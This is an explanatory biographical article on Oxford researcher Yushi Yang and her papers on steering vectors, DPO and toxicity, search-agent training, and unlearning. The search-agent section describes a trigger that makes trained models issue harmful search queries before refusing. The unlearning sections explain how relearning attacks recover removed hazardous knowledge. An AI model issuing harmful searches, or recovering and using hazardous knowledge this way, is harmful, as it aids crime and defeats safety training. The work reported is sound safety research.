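# Yushi Yang: Oxford researcher in language model interpretability

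## Who is Yushi Yang, and how did she come to study language models?

Yushi Yang is a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies digital technology and society. She studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and especially what happens inside them when developers train them to behave well. Developers rely on that training to keep a model from abusing its users or helping with a crime. It works much of the time, but later training can weaken it, and the reasons for either result aren't obvious. In her main papers, Yang looks for those reasons in the model's internal computations and then tries to use what she finds to improve training. She led one paper on how a common training method makes models less toxic and another on how teaching a model to search the web can undermine its refusals. She has also worked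 with colleagues on removing dangerous knowledge from models and on testing whether benchmarks measure what their makers intend.

### Some basic ideas

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draft a reply to a rude note from a neighbour. The model cuts the request into short pieces of text, called tokens, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A stack of layers then computes further numbers from these. All the numbers that arise on the way are the model's activations. For each token the layers share one running list, the residual stream. A layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that in simplified form

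x′ = x + f(x),

where x is the list before the layer, f(x) is the layer's contribution and x′ is what the next layer receives. From the final list the model works out which token of the reply should come next.

A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to lines in that space, which they call directions. In the neighbour's case, one direction might run from a civil reply to an abusive one. A common way to find it is to run the model on many civil and many abusive texts, average the activations for each group, and subtract the civil average from the abusive one. If d is the resulting vector, scaled to length one, then the product x · d measures how far the model's state x lies towards abuse. A direction found this way may accompany the behaviour without causing it, so researchers also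 push the activations along the line and check whether the reply changes. This is one kind of interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the researcher Neel Nanda compared interpretability to inventing "the biology of neural networks".

Most of Yang's questions come from post-training. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of general text, including abuse. Post-training is the further training that developers then use to shape how the model behaves. In instruction tuning, they show it requests with good answers, which produces an instruction-tuned model that follows ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. They may also train it on pairs of better and worse answers, or reward it for completing tasks with tools such as a search engine. After post-training,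 the model writes a firm and polite letter for the person with the rude neighbour. But one cannot tell from the letter alone whether post-training removed the model's capacity for abuse or only taught the model not to use it, and the difference matters once somebody trains the model again.

### From statistics to language models

Yang came to language model research from statistics. According to her personal website, *Yushi Yang*, she studied mathematics, operational research, statistics and economics at the University of Warwick from 2017 to 2020, and won academic prizes there in 2018 and 2019. Her Oxford Internet Institute profile, also titled *Yushi Yang*, gives the degree as "Mathematics and Statistics", but what appears to be an older version of the profile, under the same title, lists all four subjects. The shorter name is therefore probably a simplification.

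She then took two master's degrees in a row. For the first, in Statistical Science at Oxford (2020 to 2021), she wrote a thesis estimating rates of modern slavery in Romania. The Oxford Internet Institute also mentions an early project on whether gun violence is contagious. Both projects were in social statistics and don't appear to have involved language models.

Yang began working with language models during her second degree, in Artificial Intelligence at Imperial College London (2021 to 2022). In 2022, for Imperial and the advertising technology company The Trade Desk, she built a software package that used BERT, an early language model from Google, to track how favourably public news covered a brand. The same year she trained models that handle images and text together to classify the emotions that artworks stir in viewers. In both projects she used language models to measure opinion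 or feeling, and she later turned to studying how the models themselves work.

Yang then worked as a data analyst intern at the United Nations Development Programme from 2022 to 2023, where she automated the mapping of topics in the organisation's projects using Microsoft software for managing internal knowledge. In 2023 she worked on a film recommender for the Human-Centred Computing Group at Oxford. Her system used collaborative filtering, which suggests what people with similar tastes have liked, and ran on a decentralised data platform. The Oxford Internet Institute describes the web application as privacy-preserving.

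In September 2023 she began her DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in Social Data Science, with a scholarship from the institute for exceptional merit. In 2025 she also worked as an AI engineer at Reply, a technology consultancy, where she developed multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide up a task, for clients in the car, aviation and banking industries. In 2026 she joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI division of the company that owns Facebook, as a research scientist intern. Her team works on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and agents (models that act through tools).

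Her position at the end of 2026 is less certain. Yang's site is undated, but it must come from the middle of the year, because it lists a paper that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted on 26 May and describes another, since published, as still under review. She gives only the year for the internship, so it may have ended. The doctorate is probably still under way. Full-time students take three to four years, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's programme description, *DPhil in Social Data Science*, so Yang, who started in September 2023, would finish between autumn 2026 and autumn 2027. The latest dated evidence is *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), a paper on unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model. The version revised on 26 November 2026 gives Yang's affiliation as the University of Oxford. Authors often keep the affiliation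 under which they did the work, so this is good evidence of a continuing tie to Oxford but weaker evidence of her exact role.

### How her interests changed

Yang turned to AI safety after starting her doctorate. In an older Oxford Internet Institute profile, her aim is to combine images, text and other data in models that could help with healthcare and social science, and her listed interests include neither safety nor interpretability. In a later summary in the institute's *DPhil Students* directory, she is "developing interpretability methods to improve safety mechanisms in large language models". Her fuller current profile lists post-training first, then AI safety, then mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that traces behaviour to particular parts of a model. In mid-2026, the three themes on her own site are post-training, agents and alignment (the effort to make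 AI systems act as people intend), and interpretability is no longer listed.

None of these texts has a date, but their order can be inferred fairly safely, because the first matches the projects she did before the doctorate and the last includes the Meta internship. Her papers follow the same order. The earliest on her site, from 2024, is about medical question answering, which is close to the healthcare plans she arrived with. The first versions of her two papers on agents date from the last months of 2025, the year in which she also built agents for Reply's clients. The dates don't show whether the job prompted the research.

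Her research has changed less than the new labels suggest, though. Her 2026 paper on search agents still relies on directions in the residual stream, according to its abstract in the ACL Anthology. She and her co-authors use one such direction to explain why training went wrong, then build it into the training as a correction. Interpretability used to be the subject of her research and is now one of its tools, a more modest but arguably more useful role.

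### The lab and her co-authors

Yang belongs to the Reasoning with Machines Lab, a group at the institute led by Adam Mahdi that works mainly on evaluation. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Reasoning with Machines AI Lab* lists aims that include new tests of reasoning, the study of where models fail, and research on how people interpret and rely on machine reasoning. The group also studies how models work internally. The lab's shared focus on evaluation explains why several papers Yang joined are about measurement, although the ones she leads are mostly about internals and training.

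The lab's emphasis has also shifted somewhat. An October 2025 news item from the Oxford Internet Institute, *OII researchers to explore LLM interpretability at EMNLP 2025*, listed the lab's research areas as evaluation, AI safety, mechanistic interpretability and human interaction with language models. The institute's profile page, *Dr Adam Mahdi*, lists "agentic AI for science" in place of mechanistic interpretability.

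Mahdi is an associate professor at the institute, which he joined in 2021 after research posts in biomedical engineering at Oxford and at North Carolina State University. He co-authored all seven papers on Yang's site.

Harry Mayne is her closest contemporary. He started the same doctorate in the same month, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Harry Mayne*, and works in the same lab, supervised by Mahdi and the Oxford engineer Jakob Foerster. He came from economics. On his website, *Harry Mayne*, he says his main question is whether models can reliably explain their outputs in ordinary language. Yang's question is related, but she studies a model's underlying computation, whereas he tests what the model says about itself. Each has helped on the other's paper, and the two presented the results in the same poster session in Suzhou, China, on 7 November 2025.

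Filip Sondej, an independent researcher, is her main collaborator outside the lab. He is second author of her paper on toxicity, and the two have worked on unlearning together for about two years. In June 2025, Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, described eight months of work and hundreds of small experiments, which puts the start in the autumn of 2024. Sondej and Yang (2025) presented a first full method in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, and *RepSelect* grew out of that method.

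Andrew Lee is fourth author of both papers that Yang has led at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), one of the leading conferences in the field. Andrew Bean has co-written three papers with her, on medical questions, on how models explain their own decisions, and on benchmarks.

### Her papers

Other researchers publish under the name Yushi Yang, so the papers below are only those linked to her by her site, her forum profile or an Oxford affiliation. NeurIPS and ICML are two of the largest machine learning conferences, and EACL is the European conference on computational linguistics.

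- 2024, NeurIPS workshop: *Evaluating Fine-Tuning Efficiency of Human-Inspired Learning Strategies in Medical Question Answering*. First of four authors.
- June 2025, AI Alignment Forum: *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report. Second of three.
- 2025, on the NeurIPS programme: *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. Second of two.
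- November 2025, EMNLP: *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, on Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains models on pairs of answers. First of five.
- November 2025, EMNLP: *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, on models' explanations of themselves. Third of seven, after Mayne and Ryan Othniel Kearns.
- 2025, NeurIPS: *Measuring What Matters*, on the validity of benchmarks. One of the middle names in a long list headed by Bean.
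- July 2026, ICML in Seoul: *It's a TRAP! Task-redirecting agent persuasion benchmark for web agents* (2026). Second of ten, after K. Korgul.
- 2026, EMNLP: *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. First of five.
- Accepted for the main conference of EACL 2027: *RepSelect*. Second of three, with a contribution equal to Sondej's.

Yang's site also omits a November 2024 paper on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a particular direction.

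Yang's site is out of date on the last two papers in the list, showing the search paper as under review at EMNLP and *RepSelect* at NeurIPS. The search paper is now in the EMNLP proceedings, and *RepSelect* was accepted at EACL five months after its first version of June 2026. Versions of both were also on the ICML programme that summer, *RepSelect* under a slightly different subtitle. These were probably workshop presentations, since such conferences do not normally publish a paper that has already appeared in another's main proceedings.

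## What did she help discover about how models work inside?

In November 2024 Yang was second author, after Harry Mayne, of a short paper on steering vectors, which push a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its activations. Steering needs no further training, but nobody can tell which concepts a vector contains by looking at its numbers. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed that using sparse autoencoders to identify these concepts, an apparently natural approach, gives misleading answers.

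### Making a steering vector and reading it

Their main example was corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. One question in the data informs the model that it will now be less helpful to users on the free tier, and asks whether it consents. The researchers append the accepting answer to one copy of the question and the refusing answer to another. They record the activations at the answer letter in each copy and subtract. Then they average over many questions:

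v = average over x of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)],

where x is a question, y⁺ and y⁻ are the two answers, and a is the list of activations. Whatever the two copies share cancels out. The letters A and B swap at random between questions, so the letter itself should cancel too. Other things may not. All the corrigibility questions are about changing an AI system, so the vector might also contain something about computers in general, and a reliable reading would reveal that.

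The reading tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features. Researchers name a feature after the texts on which it fires. The SAE's encoder computes

f(a) = σ(W a + b).

Each row of W measures how far the activations a point towards one feature, the bias b adds a fixed number to each feature's score, and σ turns every score below a threshold into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the scores. Mayne and colleagues used a public SAE for layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The SAE has 16,384 features, of which 173 are active on average. A steering vector has the same length as the activations, so one can feed it to the encoder and read off the features. Earlier researchers had done this with mixed results. Some features looked irrelevant, and vectors rebuilt from the features often steered badly.

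### Why the reading misleads

An SAE learns from ordinary activations, which are much larger than steering vectors. When a steering vector goes through the encoder, W v is therefore small, and the bias largely determines the result. Mayne and colleagues showed this by encoding a vector of zeros. Feature 4888 scored highest, at 89.06. It also scored highest for the corrigibility vector, at 95.04, so about 94% of that score came from the bias. Feature 15603 came second both times, scoring 35.94 for the zeros and 36.34 for the corrigibility vector. The same two features ranked highest for all seven behaviours studied, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination.

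Multiplying the steering vector until it is as long as an ordinary activation doesn't fix this, because ordinary activations have a constant part that is present whatever the text. Along feature 4888 that part is strongly negative, and the encoder has a bias of 86.20 to offset it, so the feature scores around zero on ordinary text. (The paper doesn't explain why the zeros score slightly more than the bias.) Both copies of a question contain the constant part, so subtracting one from the other removes it from the steering vector. Multiplication can't restore it, and the encoder still adds the bias. The corrigibility vector adds about 6 to the score of feature 4888, so a vector ten times as long would add about 60 and move the score further from zero.

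Even without the bias, the encoder could not represent the negative parts of a steering vector, because σ allows no negative scores. Suppose a feature fires at 2 on the accepting answer and at 5 on the refusing one. Its weight in the difference should be −3, but the lowest score the encoder can give is 0. Of the features that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative prompts and so needed negative weights. Among the 100 features with the largest differences, 58 had negative differences for corrigibility, as did between 44 and 56 for each of the other six behaviours.

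The missing minus signs can also create false positives. Feature 14004 fires strongly on answers that resist correction and not on those that accept it, so the corrigibility vector points away from it, but its SAE score is 0.00. Feature 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction to 14004, with a cosine similarity of −0.82, where −1 means exactly opposite. A vector that points directly away from 14004 therefore points largely toward 3517. As a result, the SAE decomposition includes 3517 as a component of corrigibility, although this feature rarely fires on either kind of answer in the prompts that produced the vector.

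Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the activations for each answer separately, then subtracting the feature scores. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the subtraction can produce negative weights. The drawback is that every pair needs two encodings, each with its own error, and they left testing the method to future work. They also doubted whether a steering vector has a single correct interpretation. Pushing the model away from one feature may affect it differently from pushing it towards the opposite feature, and which of these a vector does could depend on the text. The experiments cover one layer of one small model, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but the argument about negative weights follows from how these SAEs work.

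### What researchers have done since

Several later methods also encode first and subtract afterwards, mainly to improve steering rather than to read an existing vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) encoded positive and negative examples separately, amplified the features that best distinguished them, and took the difference between the rebuilt activations. They reported that success rates rose by 4 to 16 percentage points. For corrigibility, however, the rate was 30%, compared with 28% for a plain difference of averages, which is a difference of one answer in a test of 50 prompts. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) also subtracts average feature scores, which solves the problem with the bias, but it keeps only the features with the largest positive differences and so discards the negative half again.

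Other researchers have changed the SAE itself. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, built one that keeps the largest scores whether they are positive or negative, so a single feature can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one such two-sided feature can push a model in both directions. But in a blinded check, they rarely found features whose two sides people could name as opposites. Allowing negative scores may therefore correct the arithmetic without making the features much easier to interpret. Near-opposites such as 14004 and 3517 may have a mathematical explanation. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), when the data vary along a single line and are often active on it, the best SAE without negative scores uses two features that point in exactly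 opposite directions.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a small SAE, with only 16 features, on the differences between paired activations, so that differences were its normal input. It split a vector for medical text into directions for cell signalling, treatment, research findings and disease. In seven of eight settings, these smaller directions affected the model's answers more consistently than the original vector did. Singular value decomposition, a much older technique, scored higher than the SAE in five of the eight, although it found different concepts. Training on differences therefore seems a sound answer to the first problem in the 2024 paper, but it's less clear that an SAE is needed.

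Researchers also disagree about whether SAE features are useful for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, found that simple baselines beat SAEs, and they cited the 2024 paper by Mayne and colleagues among earlier mixed results. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that much depends on choosing features that affect the model's output, since some mainly respond to its input. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, then relabelled SAE features using tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. On *AxBench*, the relabelled features steered Gemma-2-9b nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, but less well than a plain written instruction. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because Jørgensen and Hansen set the steering strength separately for each feature, while *AxBench* used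 one strength for all. Their result is compatible with the 2024 paper because they adjust one feature within an ordinary activation and never run a steering vector through the encoder.

### How preference training reduces toxicity

Yang's first-author paper at EMNLP 2025 corrects an explanation with a similar gap, one that counted the parts of a model that promote toxicity and neglected those that work against it. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt x. Let r(x, y) be the logarithm of how much more likely answer y has become since training began. DPO then minimises

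loss = −log s(β[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, β a constant and s an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻. The researchers used 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, with an extra penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour.

The earlier explanation, from Andrew Lee and colleagues in 2024, concerns the neurons in a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each neuron adds m·v to the residual stream, where the vector v is fixed by training and the activation m depends on the text. Lee and colleagues argued that DPO works by lowering the activations of a few toxic neurons, whose vectors point towards abusive words. Lee later co-wrote the revised version of Yang's paper, which calls his account incomplete.

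To measure toxicity inside a model, Yang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. It computes P(toxic) = s(w·x + c), where x is now the average of the final residual stream over a text and c is a constant. They trained it on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and it classified 91% to 96% of unseen comments correctly, depending on the model. The probe's weights w give a direction for toxicity. Subtracting w from the activations made the models' output less toxic, which is evidence that the direction influences behaviour.

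Yang and colleagues tested the neurons with activation patching, which means copying activations from one version of a model into another. They took the model before DPO, set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO, and left the rest alone. Then they gave it 1,199 prompts designed to provoke extreme toxicity, and a separate classifier scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, DPO lowered the score from 0.496 to 0.241. Patching the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction lowered it only to 0.488, which is about 3% of the full drop. That is about fifty times those neurons' share of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, so Lee and colleagues had picked out neurons that matter, but too few to explain most of the drop. Their account does best in GPT-2 Medium, the small, old model in which Yang and colleagues set out to recheck it,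 but it explains only 24% of the effect there.

### The four groups of neurons

The rest of the effect comes from small shifts all over the network. DPO hardly changes the neurons' vectors, whose cosine similarity before and after training is 0.99, so what changes is mostly the activations. A neuron then contributes less to toxicity if its activation falls and its vector points towards toxicity, or if its activation rises and its vector points away. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that contributed less after DPO into four groups:

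| Group | Vector points | Activation before DPO | Change under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | towards toxicity | positive | falls |
| TN | towards toxicity | negative | falls further below zero |
| AP | away from toxicity | positive | rises |
| AN | away from toxicity | negative | rises towards zero |

Lee and colleagues had considered only TP neurons. In Llama, each group holds about a quarter of the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell. Across the four models in the study, such neurons make up 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons. The contribution of the others rose, so the overall drop in toxicity is the difference between the two effects.

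The last column of the table is less of a discovery than it may seem, because the researchers selected neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell. Since the neurons' vectors stayed nearly constant, that choice determines the direction of each shift. In an appendix, the researchers also report practically no correlation, between 0.001 and 0.004, between a neuron's shift and its alignment with toxicity, and they describe the shifts as largely random. DPO probably doesn't single out these groups in any strong sense, though a tendency too slight to show up in the correlation could still add up over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

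Patching gives better evidence that the groups matter. In Llama, patching TP alone lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.488. Adding AN lowered it to 0.465, adding TN lowered it to 0.391, and patching all four groups lowered it to 0.278, about 85% of DPO's effect. Patching the neurons that had moved the wrong way raised toxicity from 0.496 to 0.536.

Yang and colleagues then tried to imitate DPO without training. Their rule selects the neurons in each group that are most closely aligned with the probe, then multiplies their activations by 0.99 in TP and AN and by 1.01 in TN and AP. Activations therefore fall where a neuron's vector points towards toxicity and rise where it points away. The rule uses only a neuron's alignment and the sign of its activation, because it isn't known in advance which neurons DPO would move the right way. They recommend changing 55% of the neurons in each group.

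### Do the new methods beat DPO?

According to the paper, patching all four groups matches or beats DPO, and editing the activations beats DPO. The full results are more mixed. The table gives toxicity scores, with F1 in brackets. F1 measures how many tokens the model's continuations share with real Wikipedia sentences, and higher is better.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Four groups patched | Activations edited (55%) |
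|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 (0.193) | 0.210 (0.195) | 0.139 (0.170) | 0.203 (0.183) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 (0.225) | 0.241 (0.221) | 0.278 (0.207) | 0.241 (0.196) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 (0.231) | 0.245 (0.228) | 0.260 (0.213) | 0.216 (0.210) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 (0.221) | 0.191 (0.223) | 0.138 (0.209) | 0.125 (0.202) |

Patching reduces toxicity more than DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral but less in Llama and Gemma. Editing reduces it more than DPO in every model except Llama, where the two tie. (An appendix gives Mistral's toxicity score after DPO as 0.221 instead of 0.191, but patching and editing both score lower than either figure.) Editing also lowers F1 more than DPO does in every model, but it raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by less. In Llama, the logarithm of perplexity is 1.96 after editing and 2.69 after DPO. Editing more neurons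 reduces toxicity further. At 80%, Llama's toxicity score drops to 0.045, but its F1 falls to 0.186.

A second version of the method replaces the probe with the difference between a few swear words and a few friendly words such as "hello" and "thanks". At 55% it does worse than DPO in all four models. At 80% it beats DPO in all four, but in Llama the logarithm of perplexity rises from 1.94 to 5.82, an almost fifty-fold increase in perplexity. So a small nudge to very many neurons can do much of what DPO does, which supports the paper's explanation. The method takes fewer resources than DPO and is sometimes stronger, but it isn't better in every respect.

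The weakest assumption in the analysis is that toxicity lies along a single direction. Yang and her colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium by extracting three directions, which corresponded roughly to strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the neurons' vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one of these directions and away from it on another, and the four groups were no longer consistent. The groups are therefore best understood as relative to one probe, not as natural parts of the model. The study also covers only toxicity, in models of up to eight billion parameters that had not already been trained to follow instructions. Yang and her colleagues expect similar groups for other goals with two opposing sides, such as truth and misinformation, but haven't tested this.

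They argue more broadly that safety training leaves harmful capabilities "merely thinly masked", because DPO barely alters the neurons' vectors and spreads small shifts across the whole network. They also argue that a small disturbance anywhere in the model might bring those capabilities back. The near-identical vectors are good evidence that a model keeps its capacity for toxic text after DPO. The claim about small disturbances is a prediction, since they did not retrain or damage their DPO models to see whether toxicity returned. It agrees with an earlier result they cite, in which removing 3% of a model's parameters, chosen for the purpose, was enough to undo its safety training.

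## Can knowledge of a model's insides make its training safer?

Yang's next first-author paper, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, comes close to testing the prediction that small disturbances can undo safety training. She and four colleagues released it in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. They took models that already refused harmful requests, taught them to use a search engine, and checked whether the models still refused. They mostly did, unless something made them search before they could refuse.

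### How search training weakens refusals

Agentic reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a model to use tools. In this study, the model received factual questions, some of which required several searches, and alternated between reasoning and searching until it answered. A correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer earned at most 0.3. No part of the reward depended on safety. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model of 3 billion, and let them search either Google or a stored copy of Wikipedia. They used two common training algorithms: PPO, which trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going, and GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question.

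The tests used 1,170 harmful requests from four public benchmarks, on subjects such as cybercrime and fake news. Another language model scored, from 0 to 100, how firmly each reply refused, how safe the whole answer was, and how safe each search query was. On a sample of 100 requests, its scores correlated well with human raters' scores (0.82 to 0.88), though the humans were somewhat stricter.

The search-trained models still refuse harmful requests when no one interferes with them. With the stored Wikipedia, the 7B Qwen scored 92.5 for refusal, compared with 91.8 for the instruction-tuned model it started from, and Llama scored 97.1, compared with 96.2. With Google, Qwen scored 91.1, slightly below its starting model's 95.8. When someone asks how to launder money, Qwen typically declines and then searches for the legal consequences of money laundering.

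The researchers' trigger reverses that order by making the model search before it has refused. Some versions work through the user's message, and others fix the opening of the model's reply. The queries then follow the harmful request closely, and the model often keeps searching for further details. Search safety fell from 72.3 to 22.7 in Qwen and from 37.5 to 11.4 in Llama, drops of 68.6% and 69.6%. Qwen's search safety stayed at 60 or above when the model was made to begin with a friendly agreement but no search, so most of the drop comes from the early search itself. When a search immediately followed a refusal, Qwen's refusal score stayed at 92.5, but the safety of its answers fell from 89.5 to 70.9.

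The full results show that the two large percentages are drops from the search-trained models' own scores without the trigger. The paper's introduction mistakenly describes them as drops relative to the instruction-tuned models. Those models also do badly under the trigger, with search safety scores of 37.0 for Qwen and 22.5 for Llama. Search training lowers these scores by at most about 14 points for Qwen and 11 for Llama, though the scores being compared may come from slightly different versions of the trigger. Search training makes the weakness worse, but much of it seems to exist before that training.

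Search training still appears to make models less safe. Over 200 training steps, search safety under the trigger declined while accuracy on factual questions rose. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favours queries that mirror the question. Such queries are useful for trivia but dangerous when the question is how to commit a crime. Some models had learned the habit so thoroughly that they searched unsafely even without the trigger. On plain harmful requests, the 14B Qwen scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for search safety, so a model's verbal refusal doesn't reliably indicate that its searches are safe.

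### Turning a direction into a penalty

To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers compared activations at the start of a search. In Qwen, they subtracted the average for harmful requests without the trigger from the average for harmful requests with it. Llama rarely searched without the trigger, so there they subtracted the average for harmless requests instead. Each difference gave a direction in that model's activations. By step 200 of search training, both models were about 2.5 times as far along their direction as the instruction-tuned versions. The directions existed before search training, and the new reward pushed the models further along them.

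Yang and colleagues then built the direction into the reward:

1. Before training, they compute the harmful direction d from the instruction-tuned model and scale it to length one.
2. During training, the model answers an ordinary factual question and earns its task reward.
3. A frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model reads the same text up to the point where a search begins. Its activations at that point, also scaled to length one, give a vector h.
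4. The training algorithm, GRPO, then updates the model using

reward = task reward − λ · max(0, h · d),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and is 16 in the main runs.

If h points away from harm, h · d is negative and there is no penalty. But even on harmless questions, 9.7% of Qwen's queries and 13.6% of Llama's fall on the harmful side, with an average projection of about 0.04. The penalty is then about 16 × 0.04 = 0.64, well over half the reward for a correct answer, so the model can learn to search more safely from harmless questions alone. The extra step adds only 0.3% to the computation. The frozen copy processes only the text before the query, so the penalty acts directly on that text and only indirectly on the words the model searches for.

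After 200 steps with the penalty, search safety under the trigger was 39.7 in Qwen and 24.8 in Llama, slightly above the instruction-tuned models' 37.0 and 22.5. Accuracy on factual questions barely fell. Llama's refusal score was 74.8, still below the original 79.2. The researchers describe the result as restoring the safety of the instruction-tuned models. This is broadly right, but those models already scored poorly under the trigger, and the penalty didn't fix that weakness. A score of 25 on the judge's scale means "very harmful".

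Training on harmless questions alone worked about as well as adding 8,000 harmful examples. Training only on harmful examples, with the penalty and no task reward, made the model useless as a search agent, because it either stopped searching or sent an empty placeholder as its query.

As a control, Yang and colleagues replaced d with a random direction, and safety didn't recover. They conclude that the particular direction matters. But h · d was never positive for the random direction in 30,016 training queries, so the penalty never applied and the run was equivalent to training without it. They explain this by saying that harmless queries lie on the negative side of any random direction, which can't be right because reversing such a direction would put them all on the positive side. A fairer control would use random directions that trigger the penalty about as often as the real one.

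It is also unclear which way d points. By definition it runs from safer searches towards harmful ones, so adding it to the activations should make queries less safe. In the steering tests, however, adding twice d raised search safety from 36.1 to 64.5 in the instruction-tuned Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 in Llama, and subtracting it lowered the scores. The appendix with the full steering results shows the same pattern but doesn't explain it. The researchers may have reversed the sign for these tests without mentioning it, or adding d may make the model represent a request as more clearly harmful and so respond more cautiously. If d really pointed towards safer queries during training, the formula would penalize safer queries instead of harmful ones. The recovery in safety suggests that the penalty works as intended, but the written account doesn't establish this.

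The evidence for the damage is broader than for the penalty meant to repair it. Yang and colleagues ran each of 16 training configurations only once, but the results agree across them, so a fluke is unlikely. They tried the penalty on just two models, with one algorithm, and tested it with the same trigger that had exposed the problem. It is not yet known whether the penalty would stop an attacker who knew about it, or whether other tools, such as running code, cause similar damage.

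### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

The penalty is meant to keep the model from using harmful knowledge, but it leaves that knowledge in place. Yang has also worked with Filip Sondej on removing it, which is called unlearning. Developers train a model to do badly on a "forget set" of dangerous material while preserving its performance on a "retain set" of harmless text. The loss is hard to make permanent because anyone who can download the model's weights can train it further, and such relearning attacks usually bring the knowledge back quickly.

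Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, released in June of that year, tried to avoid collateral damage. Existing methods mostly damage the model and then repair it by training on the retain set. MUDMAN computes two gradients, which give the change to each weight that would help with forgetting and the change that would help with the retain set. It then applies the forgetting change only where the two have the same sign:

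g = g_forget if sign(g_forget) = sign(g_retain), otherwise 0.

The method takes g_forget from a copy of the model that is relearning the dangerous material. The authors suspect that ordinary unlearning deactivates the responsible parts, so that training can no longer target them, and that relearning in the copy reactivates them. They also rescale the gradient to keep unlearning from slowing down.

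MUDMAN beat TAR, an earlier method, by 40%, and the sign rule accounted for most of the gain. The comparison is limited because the largest model had about one billion parameters and the researchers removed TAR's opening step to fit their set-up.

In September 2025 Sondej and Yang gave a fuller explanation of why relearning works, in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. Suppose a model is trained to forget that the capital of France is Paris. Training can make "Paris" less likely by weakening that fact, but also by weakening the model's representation of the word "capital" or its tendency to give an answer after "is". Sondej and Yang found that the update for this fact had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for Madrid and Spain, so unlearning one capital also damages the others. An attacker can then recover the fact about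 Paris by training the model on other capitals, which repairs the parts these facts share. This would explain a 2024 result by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, who recovered supposedly unlearned facts by training on different ones.

Sondej and Yang also compared 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack. Unlearning that happened before the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1% survived the attack, but the attack could usually reverse later unlearning. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models, but the pattern fits their explanation.

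To address this, Sondej and Yang removed the common part of the signal before each update. They found the average activation and the 24 directions in which activations varied most, then subtracted the parts of the activations lying along them. They did the same for the gradients flowing back through the model, with 36 directions. On biological and cyber hazards in Llama-3.1-8B, they reported a lasting drop in accuracy more than 30 times that of the best rival, Circuit Breakers. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the rival's lasting drop must have been about 3 points or less, and dividing by such a small number makes the ratio large. However, the rivals damaged general performance more. Sondej and Yang had to allow them a 3% rise in loss, because none achieved more than a one-point drop in accuracy at the 0.1% limit used for CIR.

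### RepSelect

*RepSelect*, from June 2026, applies the same idea with a simpler procedure and much wider tests. Sondej conceived the project, developed the method and ran the fine-tuning attacks. Yang analysed the model's representations, tested its general ability and its resistance to examples in the prompt, and led the writing.

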